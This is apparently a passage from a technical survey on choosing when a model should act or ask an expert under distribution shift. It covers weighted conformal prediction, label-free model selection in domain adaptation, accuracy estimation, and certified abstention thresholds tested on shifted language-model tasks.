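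"Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation" also argues that adapted features make it more likely that the source covers the target. In this example the source does cover the target's features, but nearly all the source examples with those features are of the ordinary type. DEV did well on the paper's image benchmarks, so such complete failures may be uncommon, but a low variance doesn't rule them out.

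### Weighted conformal prediction

The estimates so far come without a guarantee. Conformal prediction methods provide one by having the novice give a set of answers, instead of a single answer, that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. Researchers call this probability coverage, but we call it the hit rate here to distinguish it from the share of decisions that the novice makes itself.

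The basic method takes labelled examples that the novice hasn't trained on and scores how badly the right answer to each fits the novice's output. The score could be 1 minus the probability the novice gave that answer. For α = 10%, the method finds a cutoff that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every answer with a score below the cutoff.

If the target has more hard inputs than the source, the cutoff is too low. Tibshirani and colleagues correct it with importance weights. For a new input x, source example i counts with probability

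w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)),

and the remaining probability, which belongs to x itself, goes to an infinitely bad score. They proved that the hit rate is then at least 1 − α under covariate shift, provided the true ratio is known up to a constant factor and every target input can occur in the source.

They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, with five input variables and an artificial shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% prediction intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average. Using true weights raised this to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. The weighted results varied more between splits than results without a shift, because the effective sample size was smaller. The test was favourable to weighting, since it had few variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. In simulations with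 increasingly strong shifts, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) likewise found that weighted methods were conservative on average, but their estimates varied widely.

Because this method also weights the new input, it can react to an input type that the source lacks. With the true, infinite weight, the set contains every possible answer, which is a clear signal to ask for help. A cap on the weights can remove that signal. Suppose the source has no odd inputs, the operator has equal numbers of source and target inputs, and the cap on an odd input's weight is 99. With 1,000 source examples, the infinitely bad score gets 17% of the probability, which is more than α = 10%, so the set still contains every answer. With 10,000 examples, it gets only 2%, and the novice treats the odd input like any other.

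A novice could act when its prediction set contains one answer and ask for help otherwise. But as with PQ learning, the guarantee limits errors as a share of all inputs, so it doesn't directly bound selective risk.

### Controlling the risk of a threshold

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the guarantee to any bounded loss that never rises as the operator makes the rule more cautious, such as the share of all decisions on which the novice acts and is wrong. A threshold's total loss, which includes the loss from asking, doesn't qualify, because past some point asking more often adds more loss than it prevents. Selective risk doesn't qualify either, because it can also rise with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers losses that can rise in this way, but only for a finite list of thresholds and bounded weights.

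*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out two limits of the standard weighted guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over the source samples an operator might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample may lead to more risk than allowed. It also requires the true ratio.

Several recent methods address the first limit by guaranteeing acceptable risk for, say, 95% of source samples. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) does this by testing thresholds in a fixed order and using the weighted losses to check whether each one's target risk is low enough.

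Importance weighting requires a larger sample. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives explicit bounds for weighted conformal prediction. For a 95% hit rate, 95% confidence and weights of at most 4, the better of two simple bounds gives only the set of all answers until there are about 1,100 labelled source examples. The required number is proportional to the largest weight, so the odd type, with a weight of 50, needs about 13,700.

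A large maximum weight isn't always so harmful. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the source to 1% of the target. Its weight is 21, but the mean squared weight is only 1.2 because so little of the target is affected. The same paper proves a lower bound on the error of any threshold rule, and this bound depends on the mean squared weight. For the odd type, the mean squared weight is 25, which makes the bound about five times as large as it would be without a shift.

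*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the weighted estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate, halving with four times as much data, exactly when the mean squared weight is finite. That mean can be infinite when a few inputs are extremely rare in the source. The error then shrinks more slowly, and halving it might take eight times as much data.

The second limit, the need for the true ratio, is harder to overcome. Pournaderi's September paper shows that errors in the weights add a bias of unknown size to the hit rate. An operator with only the labelled source sample and the estimated weights can't tell whether the threshold suits the real target or the slightly different one that the weights describe. Only errors related to the novice's scores add to this bias, so it can be much smaller than the overall error in the weights.

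*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of setting an escalation threshold. The operator wants the novice to make at least a share β of the decisions, with a selective risk of at most α. The procedure checks the first condition using only unlabelled target inputs. For the second, it tests whether the average of w·(e − α) is below zero over the source examples on which the novice would act. If no threshold passes both tests, it certifies none.

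Liu and colleagues proved that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, and α and β are both one half, no valid procedure can be relied on to certify a threshold in every target where one would pass comfortably, however large the samples. They therefore divide the inputs into groups in advance, such as scans by machine and patient age, and assume that the weight is constant within each group. They tested this in 1,024 simulated settings. The procedure certified a threshold in 583 of them with true weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. It certified no threshold falsely in either case, whereas a simple plug-in rule without a guarantee broke its limits significantly in 662 settings. If the weight does vary within a group, and varies together with the novice's errors, the guarantee can fail without any sign in the inputs.

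Liu and colleagues also found that the difficulty depends mainly on the weights of the inputs on which the novice acts. In the odd-type example, if the threshold escalates every odd input, the novice acts only on ordinary inputs, which all have equal weights, so about 990 examples support the estimate of selective risk. The operator can evaluate this cautious threshold precisely, but has only ten examples for judging whether letting the novice act on odd inputs would be better overall.

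### Agents that act over many steps

For an agent, the natural unit to weight is a whole episode, and its weight is the product of the ratios at every step. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024), for example, multiplies the ratios of the probabilities that two policies assign to each action. If the steps are independent and the mean squared ratio at each one is 1.1, the mean squared weight of an episode is 1.1 to the power of its length, which is 2.6 for 10 steps, 117 for 50 steps and about 13,800 for 100 steps.

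A ratio of this size can come from a modest change, such as asking at random in about 33% of steps when the agent in the logs asked in 20%. With 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the effective sample size is 0.07, and reaching 40 would take about 550,000 episodes. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) bounds the variance of the estimate by the squared maximum loss times the mean squared weight, divided by the number of episodes. For 1,000 episodes with losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bound on the standard error is 3.7.

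Developers who can run the agent in the source with each candidate threshold don't need to reweight one threshold's logs to evaluate another. If the target differs from the source only in which tasks arrive, each episode needs just one weight, for its task, regardless of the episode's length. Weighting by task still fails for kinds of task that the source lacks.

Weighting single observations instead of whole episodes avoids the long product, but the threshold affects which observations occur. Suppose a robot with a high threshold asks for help at a junction, and the operator steers it down the main corridor. With a lower threshold, it would turn without asking into a storeroom that never appears in the logs. To weight the source observations for the lower threshold, the developer needs to know how often the robot would see the storeroom in the target, which requires running it in the target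 with that threshold.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard weighted conformal prediction assumes the target distribution is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the data used to set the rule. Feedback covariate shift occurs when the rule influences its own future inputs. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) covers a version with many rounds, where each new policy depends on past observations and determines what data comes next. Such methods learn from the outcomes of earlier rounds, so they can't help an operator who gets no feedback from the target.

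Changed dynamics are a separate problem. If a floor is more slippery in the target, the same action in the same position can move the agent to a different place. The weight of an episode must then include, for every movement, the ratio of its probabilities in the two environments, which can't be estimated from photographs of the new building. Weighting only by images assumes that the floor is the same. As with the doors that open in different directions, the best action for a given image may have changed, so this is not a covariate shift in the images.

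Finally, the cost formula includes h, the expert's errors, so the developer needs outcomes of expert help in the source. These are easy to get if the expert is a larger language model that can answer every source question, but harder to get from people, and a dataset that counts the expert's answers as correct hides the expert's errors. For an agent, getting these outcomes requires the expert to take over in the situations where the novice would ask, some of which the novice's earlier mistakes have made worse. YRC-0, the setting in which the expert is absent from training, has no such outcomes to weight.

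The weights are also valid only if the expert is as accurate on each input in the target as in the source. An operator who knows the old building well may be less help in a new one. If the expert errs on 20% of the odd inputs, as the novice does, asking about them adds the burden of a query without reducing errors. The developer again has about ten source cases to learn this from.

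## Experiments on choosing models without target labels

The largest body of evidence on tuning without target labels comes from unsupervised domain adaptation, where researchers train a classifier on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They must choose an algorithm, its settings and when to stop training, so a project can produce thousands of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A validator scores each checkpoint without using target labels, and the researchers keep the one with the best score. In a benchmark, they do have the target labels, so they can compare the chosen checkpoint with the most accurate one in the pool, called the oracle choice.

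### How common validators work

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe most of the validators in use:

- Source accuracy is the share of source examples that the checkpoint gets right. It is a good guide if the two domains are similar.
- Entropy is the average of −Σ p log p over the target inputs. Lower is better, because an accurate model is usually confident.
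- The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which has one row of probabilities for each target input. It is high when predictions are both confident and varied.
- Soft neighbourhood density (SND) turns the similarities between target inputs' features into probabilities and takes their entropy. A high value means that each input has many close neighbours.
- ClassAMI sorts the inputs into clusters by their features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes.
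- Reverse validation uses an adapted model to label the target data, trains a second model from those labels back to the source, and measures its accuracy on the true source labels.
- DEV, described in the previous section, reweights the source losses. DEVN is a variant that rescales the weights, because DEV's correction can become enormous when the weights hardly vary.

Each validator misses some failures. Suppose a checkpoint assigns probability 1 to one class for each of two target inputs, which belong to different classes. If it gets both right, the rows of its prediction matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the nuclear norm is 2. If it puts both inputs in the first class, the nuclear norm drops to 1.41 but the entropy is zero either way, so only the nuclear norm detects the failure. Neither score detects a checkpoint that swaps the two classes and gets both inputs wrong, because its nuclear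 norm is also 2 and its entropy is also zero.

### A benchmark of one million checkpoints

Musgrave and colleagues ran ten adaptation algorithms on 31 transfer tasks, each with one set of images as the source and another as the target. They tried 100 random settings per algorithm and task and saved 20 checkpoints per run. For 19 of the tasks they did this twice, using different layers of the network as features, which brought the total to 1,000,000 checkpoints. They scored these with 35 variants of eight validators, leaving out reverse validation, which normally scores whole training runs instead of checkpoints.

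They judged each validator by how well its ranking of the checkpoints matched the ranking by target accuracy. An ordinary rank correlation treats all checkpoints alike, but a developer uses only the top one. They therefore gave more weight to checkpoints that ranked high on either score or accuracy, weighting each by the square of the better of its two relative ranks. On one task, entropy had an ordinary correlation of 84.5 out of 100 but a weighted one of only 24.7, because entropy's score was roughly the same for checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70%.

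Plain source accuracy had the best average weighted correlation for six of the ten algorithms, ClassAMI for three, and the nuclear norm for one. Source accuracy also led on Office31 and OfficeHome, two datasets of office and household objects, while the nuclear norm led on the two datasets where source accuracy did badly. SND was consistently the worst.

Even the best validator for each algorithm chose less accurate checkpoints than the oracle did. The loss averaged 3.3 to 6.3 percentage points for the six algorithms whose best validator was source accuracy, and 1.7 to 2.7 points for the other four. These figures exclude a digit-recognition task that Musgrave and colleagues treated as an outlier, where the losses were far larger. The DANN algorithm could raise accuracy on that task from 57.6% to 92.2%, but selection by source accuracy left it at 57.6%. For three other algorithms, the selected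 checkpoints had accuracies between 18% and 25%, much worse than not adapting the model.

Source accuracy can also be useless even when it is the best validator for an algorithm. On all 12 tasks from the DomainNet126 dataset, the checkpoints it selected for those six algorithms had accuracies within 0.1 points of the unadapted model's. The oracle choices were better in 69 of the 72 cases, often by several points.

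### No validator is best everywhere

Joo and Klabjan compared validators on 12 OfficeHome tasks with a single adaptation method. They used each validator to choose among eight values of a training setting in one test, and among 30 checkpoints from one run in another. The table gives the average target accuracy of the chosen models. IWCV is plain importance weighting, and InfoMax and TransScore use only target data.

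| Validator | Choosing a setting | Choosing a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible choice | 64.1% | 58.2% |
| Source accuracy | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| IWCV | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| DEV | 66.0% | 67.4% |
| InfoMax | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| TransScore | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| IW-GAE | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Oracle | 68.0% | 69.0% |

Choosing a setting by source accuracy recovered about a third of the difference between the worst and best choices, while DEV recovered about half and InfoMax 94%. Every target-only validator in the study except SND beat IWCV and DEV. IW-GAE, the method introduced in the study, did best, although it uses importance weights as IWCV and DEV do. Its check against the known source accuracies was informative, since over 720 sets of weights the error in the source group accuracies had a correlation of 0.8 with the error in the target group accuracies.

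Target-only validators don't always choose better models. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of validator on brain scans and chest X-rays. On five brain-scan transfers, the models chosen by DEV, which also uses source data, averaged 83.6% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for those chosen by InfoMax, which uses only target data. On two X-ray transfers, InfoMax did better, with 79.6% to DEV's 74.1%, and an operator without target labels couldn't have known which validator to trust for either type of image.

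*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023), a larger independent comparison, found a similar spread across 15 validators, tested on 21 transfers with six algorithms. The correlation between a validator's score and target accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65, so some validators were worse than choosing at random. Oracle selection gave an average accuracy of 69.9%. The best validators, which compare clusters with predicted classes as ClassAMI does, gave 66.3%, and selecting by source accuracy gave 65.6%. Selecting by entropy gave 62.1%, lower than the unadapted model's 63.5%, and SND gave only 34.5%. The leading validators worked better on target inputs that the algorithm hadn't adapted to, so it helps to set some unlabelled data aside.

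SND did badly in several of these studies, but in another its results depended on the algorithm it was paired with. Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022), in *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, studied targets that contain only some of the source's classes. Selecting models without target labels lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and the largest drop came from using SND with one of the algorithms. SND with a different algorithm, JUMBOT, was the only pair of label-free validator and algorithm that did reasonably well on both datasets, though it still lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on one and 6.3 on the other.

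Some of the failures came from collapsed training runs, which can score very well with a validator that uses only target data. Salvador and colleagues discarded runs whose source accuracy was below 90% of the unadapted model's. On one task, this raised the accuracy of the model SND chose from 36.1% to 85.4%. Choosing by accuracy on 100 random labelled target examples was more dependable. It usually came within about one point of the oracle, though it fell over four points short for one algorithm. One labelled example per class was not enough, and sometimes gave worse results than no labels.

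### Recent benchmarks

Choosing models without target labels still loses accuracy in recent experiments. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used ten algorithms to train over 80,000 models for 11 medical transfers, and tested 13 methods (validators) for making this choice. A good model was usually available. Choosing with target labels (the oracle) gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target data. But the best validator for each transfer fell short of the oracle by an average of 6.4 points, and by 10.6 points in the worst case. The loss in practice would be larger, because finding the best validator for a transfer also takes target labels.

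In one of these transfers, between two collections of brain scans, the oracle choice among the adapted models was 93.2% accurate. The best validator's choice was 85.7% accurate, below the 88.2% of the best unadapted checkpoint. But a developer without target labels who used source accuracy to choose an unadapted checkpoint would have got one with only 81.2%, so adaptation could still help.

Combining validators reduces the loss. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection*, Xiong and colleagues had every validator nominate one checkpoint from each algorithm, then averaged the nominees' predicted probabilities to get a reference answer for each target input. Choosing the checkpoint that agreed most with these answers cut the average shortfall on seven transfers from 9.3 points, for the best single validator, to 6.4. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports results for a simpler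 method, EnsV, which scores each model by its agreement with an ensemble of the candidates. On a transfer from photographs to sketches, the models chosen by source accuracy and by EnsV were both within about half a point of the best model, while the one chosen by DEV was 4.6 points below it. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, the model chosen by source accuracy was 9.8 points below the best, and the one chosen by EnsV was 0.9 below.

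Agreement is a good sign only if the models' errors are not too similar. If most of the nominated checkpoints make the same mistake on one kind of target input, the reference answer is wrong too, and the method penalizes any checkpoint that answers correctly.

In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) prove a guarantee for a related approach, but only under covariate shift and for models much simpler than deep networks. They train the candidates on half of the source data and a separate model on the other half. The separate model predicts the probability of each answer for every target input, and they choose the candidate with the lowest loss against these predictions. In their hardest simulation, only about 38 of 32,000 source examples came from the half of the input range that held nearly all the target data. The excess loss over a perfect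 model was 0.043 with their method, 0.136 with ordinary source validation and 0.027 with oracle selection.

The second model had to follow its training data more closely than usual. With the heavier smoothing normally chosen for good predictions, the excess loss in one test was about ten times as high. The method also relies on probabilities instead of definite answers. Rounding a 70% chance up to a certainty would discard information about how often the answer is wrong, and setting an escalation threshold requires the same information.

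### When the safe choice is available

Ericsson and colleagues also tested whether validators could detect failed adaptation. They adapted a model to each incoming batch of OfficeHome images and included the original model, which had an accuracy of 57.0%, among the candidates. Selecting the original would have avoided any harm from adaptation. But when the adaptation algorithm was SHOT, the 12 validators' choices had average accuracies between 7.5% and 35.6%.

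The results were much better with another algorithm, TENT, on artificially corrupted images, where most validators came within about a point of the oracle. But TENT also failed with some validators on OfficeHome. Keeping the original model, like asking for help, is a safe option when the novice's own judgement has become unreliable, but a score computed from the adapted model's outputs can be misleading in those same cases.

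### Average Thresholded Confidence

Validators only have to put models in order. Accuracy estimators have a harder task, which is to predict a model's accuracy in the target. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues introduced alongside their impossibility result, works as follows:

1. Give each held-out source example a confidence score, such as the highest probability or the negative entropy.
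2. Find the threshold at which the share of source examples below it equals the model's source error rate.
3. Score the unlabelled target inputs. The share below the same threshold is the predicted target error rate.

For example, suppose a novice answers ten source questions with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.55. It gets the questions at 0.90 and 0.55 wrong, so its error rate is 20%. ATC therefore sets a threshold that two of the ten scores fall below, such as 0.75. The novice then answers ten target questions with confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.51. Four of these are below 0.75, so ATC predicts an error rate of 40%.

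The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In the source data, the error at 0.90 is above it and the right answer at 0.71 is below it. These two cancel out, but the target estimate is correct only if the target data also has as many errors above the threshold as right answers below it.

Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case in which this balance holds. The novice relies on a sound feature and a cue that is sometimes misleading. In a simplified numerical example, suppose the sound evidence for the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 4. The cue adds 1 to it in 80% of source inputs and subtracts 1 in the other 20%. The novice is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence depends only on the total's absolute value.

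The model errs when the cue misleads and the sound evidence is below 1, which happens for 0.20 × 1/4 = 5% of source inputs. ATC sets its threshold at an absolute total of 0.5, because 5% of source inputs fall below it. If the cue misleads in 60% of target inputs, the true and predicted error rates both rise to 15%. But if the cue still misleads in 20% of inputs and the sound evidence ranges only from 0 to 1, the true error rate is 20% and ATC predicts 10%, because there are no longer any low-confidence right answers to balance the confident errors.

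### How accurate ATC is

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text. The table gives the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC and two older methods, average confidence and importance weighting. Average confidence uses the mean of the model's highest probability for each input as the predicted accuracy. The importance-weighting method here reweights source errors by the model's confidence alone. All three methods used model outputs calibrated on source data.

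| Target | Average confidence | Importance weighting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, same subgroups | 16.1 | 17.2 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

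ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its errors were much larger when the target contained new subgroups of familiar classes, as when a classifier trained on some dog breeds is shown others. A model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar breed, and ATC counts confident answers as correct. In the three-band example from the first section, the scores have the same distribution in both domains, so ATC would predict the source error rate of 6.6% when the true target rate is 25.5%.

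ATC's error also depends on which score it uses. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), its average error on heart scans with synthetic shifts was 3.2 points with the highest probability as the score, but 18.8 points with a score called energy. A class-specific version of ATC reduced the error with energy to 4.5 points. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) keeps ATC's thresholding step but replaces the model's own confidence with a score based on the combined predictions of two models.

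ATC chooses its confidence threshold so that the number of source inputs below it matches the number of errors. This ignores what errors and requests for help cost, so the threshold is not one for deciding when to ask. In the example with the misleading cue, the novice is wrong half the time when the size of the total is below 1, and always right above that. If asking costs 0.11 in total, the novice should ask about everything below 1, which is 10% of source inputs, at a mean cost of 0.011 per decision. With ATC's threshold of 0.5, it would ask about only 5% of inputs and miss half of the errors, at a mean cost of 0.031.

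### From ranking models to placing a cut-off

Most of these validators can't be used to choose between escalation thresholds for a fixed novice. Changing the threshold doesn't change the novice's predictions or features, so source accuracy, entropy, SND and the nuclear norm stay the same. Computing entropy only over the decisions the novice keeps would favour a very high threshold, however heavily asking is penalised, because the average falls as the novice gives up its less certain decisions.

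A validator's correct ranking of models is also little help in deciding when to ask. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.11 and an error carries a penalty of 1. If two models have error rates of 10% and 15% on every kind of input, the better one should always act alone. If the rates are 20% and 25% instead, the ranking is the same but the better model should always ask.

To set a threshold, the operator needs the error rate at each level of confidence, but ATC predicts only the overall rate. The operator could in principle use the reference answers in the agreement method, or the predicted probabilities of Weill and Wang, to estimate how often the novice is wrong in each confidence band. But the experiments above used them to choose between models, and a reference that is good enough for that can still misjudge the error rate. If it overstates every candidate's accuracy by five points,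 the ranking doesn't change, but the operator may set the threshold too low.

Joo and Klabjan's calibration experiments are more relevant to setting a threshold. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 confidence bands in the target. With temperature scaling, which adjusts the sharpness of a model's probabilities using source labels, the gap was 24.0 points on OfficeHome, 9.2 on DomainNet and 22.4 on VisDA-2017, a transfer from synthetic to real images. IW-GAE reduced these gaps to 8.9, 6.3 and 14.7 points. An earlier importance-weighted method, TransCal, had a smaller gap than temperature scaling on OfficeHome (20.8 points) but a much larger one on DomainNet (25.4).

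Even IW-GAE's gaps are large enough to change whether a novice should ask for help. If the cut-off is an 11% chance of error, a novice that reports 5% will act alone. But if its confidence is ten points too high, the true chance is 15% and it should have asked.

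## Experiments on abstention thresholds under shift

A developer without labels from the target environment can collect labelled examples of another shift and set the threshold on those. This is a form of proxy validation, and its success depends on how closely the stand-in shift resembles the real one. Most experiments on it let a model decline to answer and count the errors among the answers it gives, but leave out the expert who would take over the questions the model declines.

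### Calibrating on a stand-in shift

Kamath and colleagues tested this on question answering in 2020 and, as far as they knew, were the first to study abstention under shift in language processing. Their novice was BERT-base, a language model they trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a target dataset the novice had never seen, such as trivia questions or questions about news articles. A third dataset served as the stand-in. They averaged the results over all 20 ways to pick a stand-in and a target from five datasets other than SQuAD.

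They used the stand-in data to train a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether the novice's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), and its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the novice's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 stand-in questions, and its prediction replaced the novice's highest probability as the confidence score.

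| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, with the novice also trained on stand-in data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD data only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and stand-in data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator raised coverage by 7.8 points. Only 2.4 of those points came from the stand-in data, and the other 5.4 came from using a calibrator at all.

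Using the novice's highest probability to decide when to abstain worked badly because the novice was overconfident on unfamiliar questions. At a confidence of 0.6, it answered about 80% of SQuAD questions correctly but only about 45% of other questions. The calibrator could partly distinguish the two kinds of question by passage length. Without passage length as an input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%.

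The gain also depended on the choice of stand-in. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages, were the best stand-ins for each other. No stand-in helped much on HotpotQA, whose questions require the novice to combine several facts. A developer choosing a stand-in therefore has to guess what the target will be like.

For each score, Kamath and colleagues report the highest coverage that reached the required accuracy. Finding that coverage requires the test labels, so the results are a comparison of the scores, not a test of setting a threshold in advance.

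A threshold that a developer fixes in advance can give a very different escalation rate in the target environment than in the source. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets with natural shifts, lists this as a known problem, citing Kompa and colleagues. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), Saeed, Kumar and colleagues report that with one of their thresholds, the language model Qwen3-4B declined 11% of source inputs and 44% of shifted ones. In one run, it declined about 7% of news articles after the topics had changed in frequency, but every question from a bank's customers.

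### How Learn-then-Test certifies a threshold

Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned language models on four source tasks in which the model chooses from a list of options: classifying news topics, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions and answering science questions. They used two other tasks as proxy shifts, SciQ (another set of science questions) and Emotion (sorting short texts by the emotion they express). They used neither in the final tests of the thresholds.

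They set thresholds with Learn-then-Test, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021. For a target risk of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Split the labelled calibration examples into two halves.
2. Use one half to fit the confidence score and to propose up to eight thresholds. These are the most permissive ones with an observed selective risk of at most 2%, 3.5% and so on up to 11%.
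3. Put the candidates in order from strictest to most permissive.
4. On the other half, count the answers that the strictest candidate allows and the errors among them. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the true error rate at which there would be only a 10% chance of seeing so few errors.
5. If the bound is below 10%, the candidate passes, and the next one gets the same test. Stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed. If none passed, the model declines everything.

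Suppose the strictest candidate threshold allows 100 answers with 3 errors and passes with a bound of 6.6%. The next allows 200 answers with 12 errors and passes with a bound of 8.8%. A more permissive one allows 260 answers with 21 errors. Its observed risk is 8.1%, but its bound is 10.7%, so it fails. The developer therefore uses the threshold that allows 200 answers.

The procedure needs no correction for testing several candidates because the developer fixes their order before looking at the second half and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can therefore be chosen only if the first bad candidate passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

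The guarantee covers only targets that resemble the calibration data. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, show that a moderate shift can break such a guarantee. They set a single threshold using the same upper bound, with a target risk of 10% and an allowed failure rate of 5%. When the mix of question groups changed, the risk exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

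Even without a shift, the failure rate on science questions was 9 to 11%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any sample size. A more likely cause is that their rule tests 100 thresholds and picks the most permissive one that passes, without stopping at the first failure, so a bad threshold has many chances to pass by luck. Random variation in the test half would add to the failure rate.

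Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as easy, medium and hard ones. In the test without a shift, this removed all the failures for Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%.

### Certified thresholds on nine shifted tasks

Saeed and colleagues tested their thresholds in nine shifted environments:

- customers' questions to a bank, with 77 possible intents;
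- financial tweets, with 20 possible topics;
- MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects;
- two sets of news articles in which some topics had become much rarer;
- customer requests, half of which fit none of the listed intents, so that "none of the above" was the right answer;
- three versions of the source tasks, with the options reordered, reworded or joined by a near-duplicate.

Each model was trained three times with different random seeds, which gives 27 tests per model. A test counts as a violation if the selective risk is above the target. The three runs use the same test questions, so the 27 tests aren't independent.

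The table gives the results for a 10% target. Coverage and risk are averages over the nine environments, and an environment where the model answers nothing counts as zero risk.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Risk | Violations | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Risk | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score, certified | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
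| Conformal sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The two certified rules used Learn-then-Test on the source and proxy data together. The learned score was a logistic regression that predicted errors from the entropy, the highest probability, the margin and the number of options. With conformal sets, the model answered only if its prediction set contained a single option. Unlike weighted conformal prediction, this version had no importance weights. Its guarantee is about the hit rate, so it was not designed to limit selective risk.

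Saeed and colleagues suggest that the highest probability did worse than the learned score because the number of options varied so much. A probability of 0.6 doesn't mean the same thing with two options as with 77, and the learned score can adjust for the number of options. The Qwen3-4B results fit this explanation, since both certified rules answered about the same share of inputs, but the rule based on the learned score answered safer ones.

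The number of violations is a poor measure of how serious they were. In one run with Qwen3-0.6B and the learned score, the risk was 10.2% when the options were reworded and about 27% on MMLU, and each counts as one violation. The first may be due to chance. MMLU was also the main problem for Qwen3-4B in that run, with a risk of about 16%. MMLU's questions look like the science questions in the source, so the models answered many of them wrongly with high confidence.

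The learned score isn't always better than the highest probability. Saeed and colleagues also tested Phi-4-mini, a model from another family that they did not fine-tune. In nine tests, the certified threshold on the highest probability had no violations, while the learned score had two.

At a target of 5%, the full SHIFT-JEV method had no violations on either Qwen model, but it answered none of the shifted inputs on Qwen3-0.6B and only 1.4% on Qwen3-4B, so this result doesn't show that the method controls errors under shift. In five of the six runs, it also declined every source input. The method certified its main threshold on 400 source examples, and a 5% limit is hard to certify with so few. A candidate threshold that allows 100 answers can have at most one error. One that allows only 40 fails even with no errors, because the upper bound on its error rate is 5.6%. The method tests candidates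 in sequence and stops at the first failure. In one run, the strictest candidate failed because it allowed too few answers, so the method never reached later candidates that would have passed.

Combining the source and proxy data gave 700 examples for certifying the learned score. This was enough for Qwen3-4B to answer half of the shifted inputs at the 5% target, but with seven violations.

### The stricter of two thresholds

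Pooling the source and proxy data can hide a high risk in one of them. Suppose half of the accepted answers come from the source, with a risk of 4%, and half from the proxy tasks, with a risk of 14%. The pooled risk is 9%, which meets a 10% target, but the threshold misses that target on the proxy tasks, which are the only shifted data the developer has.

Saeed and colleagues therefore also certified one threshold on the source and another on the proxy tasks. Their original design applied the source threshold to inputs that looked familiar and the stricter of the two to inputs far from the known data. This performed almost the same as using the source threshold everywhere. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better. At the 10% target, it had three violations on Qwen3-0.6B and two on Qwen3-4B, compared with four and six for the original design. These were the fewest violations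 of any rule that still answered a useful share of inputs with both models.

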